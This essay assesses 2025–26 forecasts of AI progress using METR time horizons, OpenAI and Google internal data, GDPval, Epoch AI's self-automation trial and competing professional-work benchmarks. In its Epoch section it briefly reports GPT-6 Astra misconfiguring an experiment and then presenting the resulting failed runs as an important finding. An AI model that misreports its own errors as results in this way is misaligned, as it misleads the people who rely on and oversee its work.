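Cotra's argument about long tasks supports the opposite conclusion. She thinks an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is hard to divide among several people because each part keeps affecting the others. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a year-long one nearly always should be divided. If so, agents that could reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others doing the pieces. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself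 take two months. But the approach had already worked surprisingly well on projects with extremely clear goals. By March 2026 agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Cotra put their time horizon on projects like that at over a hundred hours.

METR's November update tested the opposite kind of work, where the goal is clear enough but nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers didn't consider a single one useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. (When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release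 in September, it also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, alongside engineering problems such as training a small language model quickly.)

The models are improving at this too. METR rated Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If no design was useful, a design evidently doesn't have to be useful to meet the bar. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Part of the gap probably comes from training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, and a computer can't check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

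### How long are the tasks inside OpenAI and Google?

Naam compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own employees' work, using 80% time horizons. His benchmark figures are estimates of the time horizon METR would find for each model, based on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than METR's own measurements. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

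He also compares the internal figures with the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. The conversion gives 26.7 hours for that model, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published that same September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and the twelve-minute figure can both be true, despite the large gap between them. The intern works under human direction on tasks that suit it, and being able to do some three-day tasks is far from being able to do four out of five of them.

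Figures from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), help to explain the gap. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That suggests a 50% time horizon of a little under three hours, about 14 times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks the ratio is four to six. The higher ratio means that length is a poor guide to which of OpenAI's tasks an agent will finish, and the type of task clearly matters a great deal. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

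At 50%, OpenAI's data and METR's may not conflict. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take an insider about two to eight hours, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of just under three hours. The adjustment is crude, because the ratio comes from a handful of coding issues and we have to assume that OpenAI measured its tasks by how long experienced staff take. But it suggests that much of Naam's gap arises because newcomers to the code take longer, a problem METR had warned about.

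Naam's article answers three objections, the first of which is to his choice of index. The index does seem to inflate the larger ratios. If GPT-6 Astra can do a working week's task with a 50% success rate, its 80% time horizon should be about 7 to 10 hours, not 26.7. Replacing the converted figure of 26.7 hours with that range lowers the ratio of 133 to between 33 and 50. The comparison of the same models, which gave 33, looks sounder.

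Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This can't explain the factor of 33, because that figure compares OpenAI's models with each other. Even if it could, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months, at 3.6 months per doubling. Anthropic may well have some lead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research. But outsiders can't properly check the Anthropic estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Naam reasonably calls this irresponsible for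 a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

The most interesting objection is that real work includes requests nobody could complete, perhaps because the data doesn't exist or the idea was wrong. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If *β* in METR's formula is 1, the 80% time horizon then shrinks by 75%, and the 50% one by only 30%. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the gap at 80%, and for some of the unusually large ratio between OpenAI's two time horizons.

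None of these adjustments explains Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. A fixed handicap makes every time horizon shorter but doesn't change how fast horizons grow. The growth may look slower because employees hand over harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, and if tasks of a given length are getting harder, the success rate will understate the progress. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. Still, if the slower growth continues, it will be a better reason than the size of the gap to doubt that METR's trend describes ordinary work.

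In November 2026, agents at one of the leading AI companies, working in the field that suits them best, finished only 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. That is enough to judge the forecast. The agents couldn't be relied on for a full day of ordinary professional work then, and there's no reason to think they could in June.

### Did the straight line beat the expert?

Schrittwieser claimed that drawing straight lines on graphs will beat most experts. Cotra's numerical forecasts, published in January 2026, are a fair test of that claim. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend from Opus 4.5's five hours implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so she set her median above the trend, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

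Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The 20 November figure of 40 hours, a working week, is twice the long-run line's value for the end of the year and about equal to Cotra's 80th percentile. The line and Cotra were therefore both too low in January, though Cotra was slightly closer. Her March guess now looks too high. At 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in November would grow to only about 52 by the end of December, although a new model could still exceed that.

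A different straight line would have done better than either. Five hours in late November 2025, doubling every four months, comes to 40 hours a year later. Anyone who fitted the line only to recent models could have found that rate in January, and Cotra had considered it. She couldn't determine from the graph whether to trust six years of data or only the last two, and her forecast ended up much closer to the six-year trend.

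## Does AI match human experts across many industries?

Schrittwieser's second forecast came true about a year early as measured by GDPval, the test he relied on for it. When he wrote his post, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. In December 2025 OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 with a rate of 70.9%, so AI had passed 50% within three months. But GDPval compares finished work, which is only part of a job. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave leading models its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees.

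### What a rate of 70.9% means

Two equally good professionals would beat each other about equally often. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless over 41.8% were ties. It may be weaker in some occupations, but it is unlikely to be weak in many. If it won or tied only 50% of comparisons in a third of the 44 occupations, it would have to average 81% in the rest. It seems fair to say that GPT-5.2 matches experts "across many industries", at least for the kind of work in GDPval.

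The jump is large enough to treat with some caution. GPT-5.2 scored 32 points more than GPT-5 had four months earlier, whereas at the earlier pace of OpenAI's models it would have scored around 46%. OpenAI made both the model and the test. It has also released the 220 tasks behind the published scores, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* mentions, so any developer can practise on them. And GPT-5 had done worse than Claude on formatting, which is probably easier to fix than legal or medical reasoning. These factors may account for some of the 32 points, but they would have to account for at least 21 to bring GPT-5.2 below 50%.

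OpenAI didn't continue the series of GDPval scores in the launch results for its next generation of models. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores for business workflows, computer-aided design and web research instead.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes scores for a version called GDPval-AA, which don't belong in the same series as OpenAI's. The tasks come from OpenAI's dataset, but OpenAI's win-or-tie rate compares models with people, while GDPval-AA ranks models against each other. It uses Elo points, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took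 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models, so it may have done worse because it stopped working sooner. Whatever the cause, the drop doesn't show whether AI had fallen behind professionals.

### Why a tie isn't parity in a job

GDPval gives models a complete request and a single attempt, which is rarely how employees work. Employees also have to find out what the client needs, notice when a spreadsheet is out of date, and know whether the finance director has already rejected an idea. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks did most of this beforehand by choosing what to ask for and which files to include. A tie means that the model did the remaining work as well as they did.

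An employer also cares how serious the failures are. A win-or-tie rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, so a model could match a professional on that rate and still be much riskier to use.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for testing current models because OpenAI designed its tasks before agents were in common use. They are promoting a rival test, but their point about agents is fair. A model that can open files, run programs and check its own work for an hour can attempt much more than GDPval's tasks require, and GDPval can't measure how well it does that additional work.

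### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch's trial more closely resembles a job. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks from the institute's work: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and designing studies. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

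Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every product if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may be meeting the easier requirements first.

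The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered graph where a human designer had made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

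Epoch tested six AI models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, even though these two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This is the most direct evidence against a strong reading of the forecast, but it's a small trial at one AI research organization. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks keeps scores down. If Epoch keeps doing this, the models could take over a growing share of its work without their average score rising much.

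### Same professions, 75% and zero

Two companies have built tests of professional work, with very different results. Mercor's APEX-Agents tests AI agents on tasks that take several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using Google's office software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, followed by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. The margins of error are almost five points, so their order means little. Opus 5.5 also leads Mercor's separate accounting test, with 61.8%.

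GDPx, the test that Kan and colleagues built at the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and software engineering. When it launched at the start of November 2026, Opus 5.5 again scored highest, but with only 12%. In law and finance, nearly every model scored zero.

Both tests include lawyers' and financiers' work, so the difference has to come mostly from how the companies chose and graded the tasks. SemiAnalysis wanted problems that the best models would solve less than a fifth of the time, and worked with 14 specialist suppliers to find them. A low score on such tasks doesn't show how far a model is from the average lawyer, who might fail many of them too. SemiAnalysis also left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI revenue to come first from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price.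 That's a sensible way to track the best models, but it makes GDPx a poor test of a forecast about "many industries".

Grading affects scores about as much as difficulty does. GDPx gives a model full marks or nothing in law and finance. Epoch's 65% would have been 0% under that rule, since none of the work was good enough to use. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, also requires an answer to meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra passed it on 31% of attempts. Scores can also differ between two versions of the same test. On AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis gets 69% and 60% with its own implementation.

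Familiar questions can also raise a score. Mercor wrote new questions in the style of BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web. Opus 5.5 scores 88.5% on the original and 60.5% on Mercor's extended version. The new questions may be harder, but developers have also had much longer to prepare for the old ones. APEX-Agents has public tasks too, so the 75% score on it may be slightly inflated.

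Neither company is neutral. Mercor recruits professionals to produce training material for AI companies, so it benefits when those companies train and test their models on professional work. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, and it credits startups that build practice tasks for AI models with making tests like GDPx possible. Those startups benefit when a test shows how much the models still have to learn. These interests don't make either set of scores wrong, but the companies chose how hard to make the tasks, and that choice accounts for much of the difference between 75% and 12%.

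Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, comes close to summarizing the second forecast's status fairly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether the model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". He adds that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. As of 5 December 2026, Schrittwieser's forecast is right if "performance" means the quality of a well-specified piece of work, which GDPval measures. It is wrong if "performance" means doing the expert's job, and there is no sign that this will change by 31 December.

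### Where AI already beats specialists

Schrittwieser's third forecast, that models will "frequently outperform experts on many tasks" by the end of 2027, has partly come true. On a loose reading, GPT-5.2 met it by December 2025, though only on everyday tasks. A stricter test is whether AI can do what leading specialists have tried and failed to do.

AI can match human experts in mathematics. Some prime numbers are very close together, like 41 and 43, and mathematicians want to find the smallest gap that keeps recurring however far they count. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped to reduce it to 186, an improvement nine times as large as hers. OpenAI published that proof when it launched the model, along with another in which Astra improved a result on unusually large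 gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

Computer security is a second case, although OpenAI's announcement includes no direct comparison with people. Experts who tested Astra without its usual safeguards found that it could take control of well-defended web browsers through previously unknown flaws. Few human specialists can do this. In another test, meant to use known flaws, Astra found two new ones and used those.

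Proofs and break-ins are easier to check than the judgment that Epoch's tasks required, which helps in training. But easy checking doesn't guarantee that AI will match experts. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, it is always clear whether a run was won, yet top players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model in Epoch's tests, wins 20%.

The gaps are closing quickly, though. Six months before those tests, the leading models struggled to finish the game at its easiest setting, and now they win over 90% of runs at that setting. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best GDPx score rose from 12% to 19.3% in under four weeks, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. With a year to go, the third forecast looks safe if success on a collection of separate tasks counts. It is much less certain that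 AI will clearly outperform experts in most fields, including the parts of their work that nobody has written down as a task.

### Was 2026 a pivotal year for business?

Schrittwieser also expected 2026 to be "pivotal" for bringing AI into the wider economy. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI*, published in December 2025, described companies as only just starting to use AI at scale.

A year later, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined how business customers use its most capable reasoning models. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests to all models rose only 1.4-fold. The top models' share of requests therefore grew 2.5-fold, and most of the 3.5-fold increase came from people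 switching to stronger models rather than using AI more.

The number of customers is growing too. OpenAI's *The participation economy* reports that more than 2 million businesses use ChatGPT every week, twice as many as a year earlier. This growth is fast, but it isn't evidence of a turning point, because the figures come from a company describing its own customers and count only requests and businesses. A firm could send many more requests without producing anything more. Hong and colleagues think that AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

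Part of the reason may be the time it takes to check the model's work. If the other times haven't changed, the GDPval paper's formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 times at GPT-5.2's rate of 70.9%, compared with 1.12 times for GPT-5. A model that never lost a comparison would raise this to only 3.5 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking. To save more time, a company has to decide which work it no longer needs to check and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

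This supports the view that the pace of economic change depends more on organisations than on models. OpenAI calls the difference between what AI can do and the value people get from it a "capability overhang". Its 2025 report compares AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which created significant value after firms found ways to use them at scale. If that's right, economic change could stay slow for years while models keep improving.

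Hong and colleagues argue that companies are slow to adopt AI mostly because the models aren't good enough yet. When a product meets 65% of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the rest, so the employer gains little until the model can do the whole task. Then the employer hands the task over to the model, as Epoch has begun to do with its charts. On this account, adoption could speed up suddenly as models reach the required standard in one task after another.

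If limited AI capability is holding back companies' use of AI, use should grow fastest where the models improve most. OpenAI's researchers tested this by comparing GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with the growth in use of the top models across 19 kinds of department. The correlation was 0.34, so the gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.
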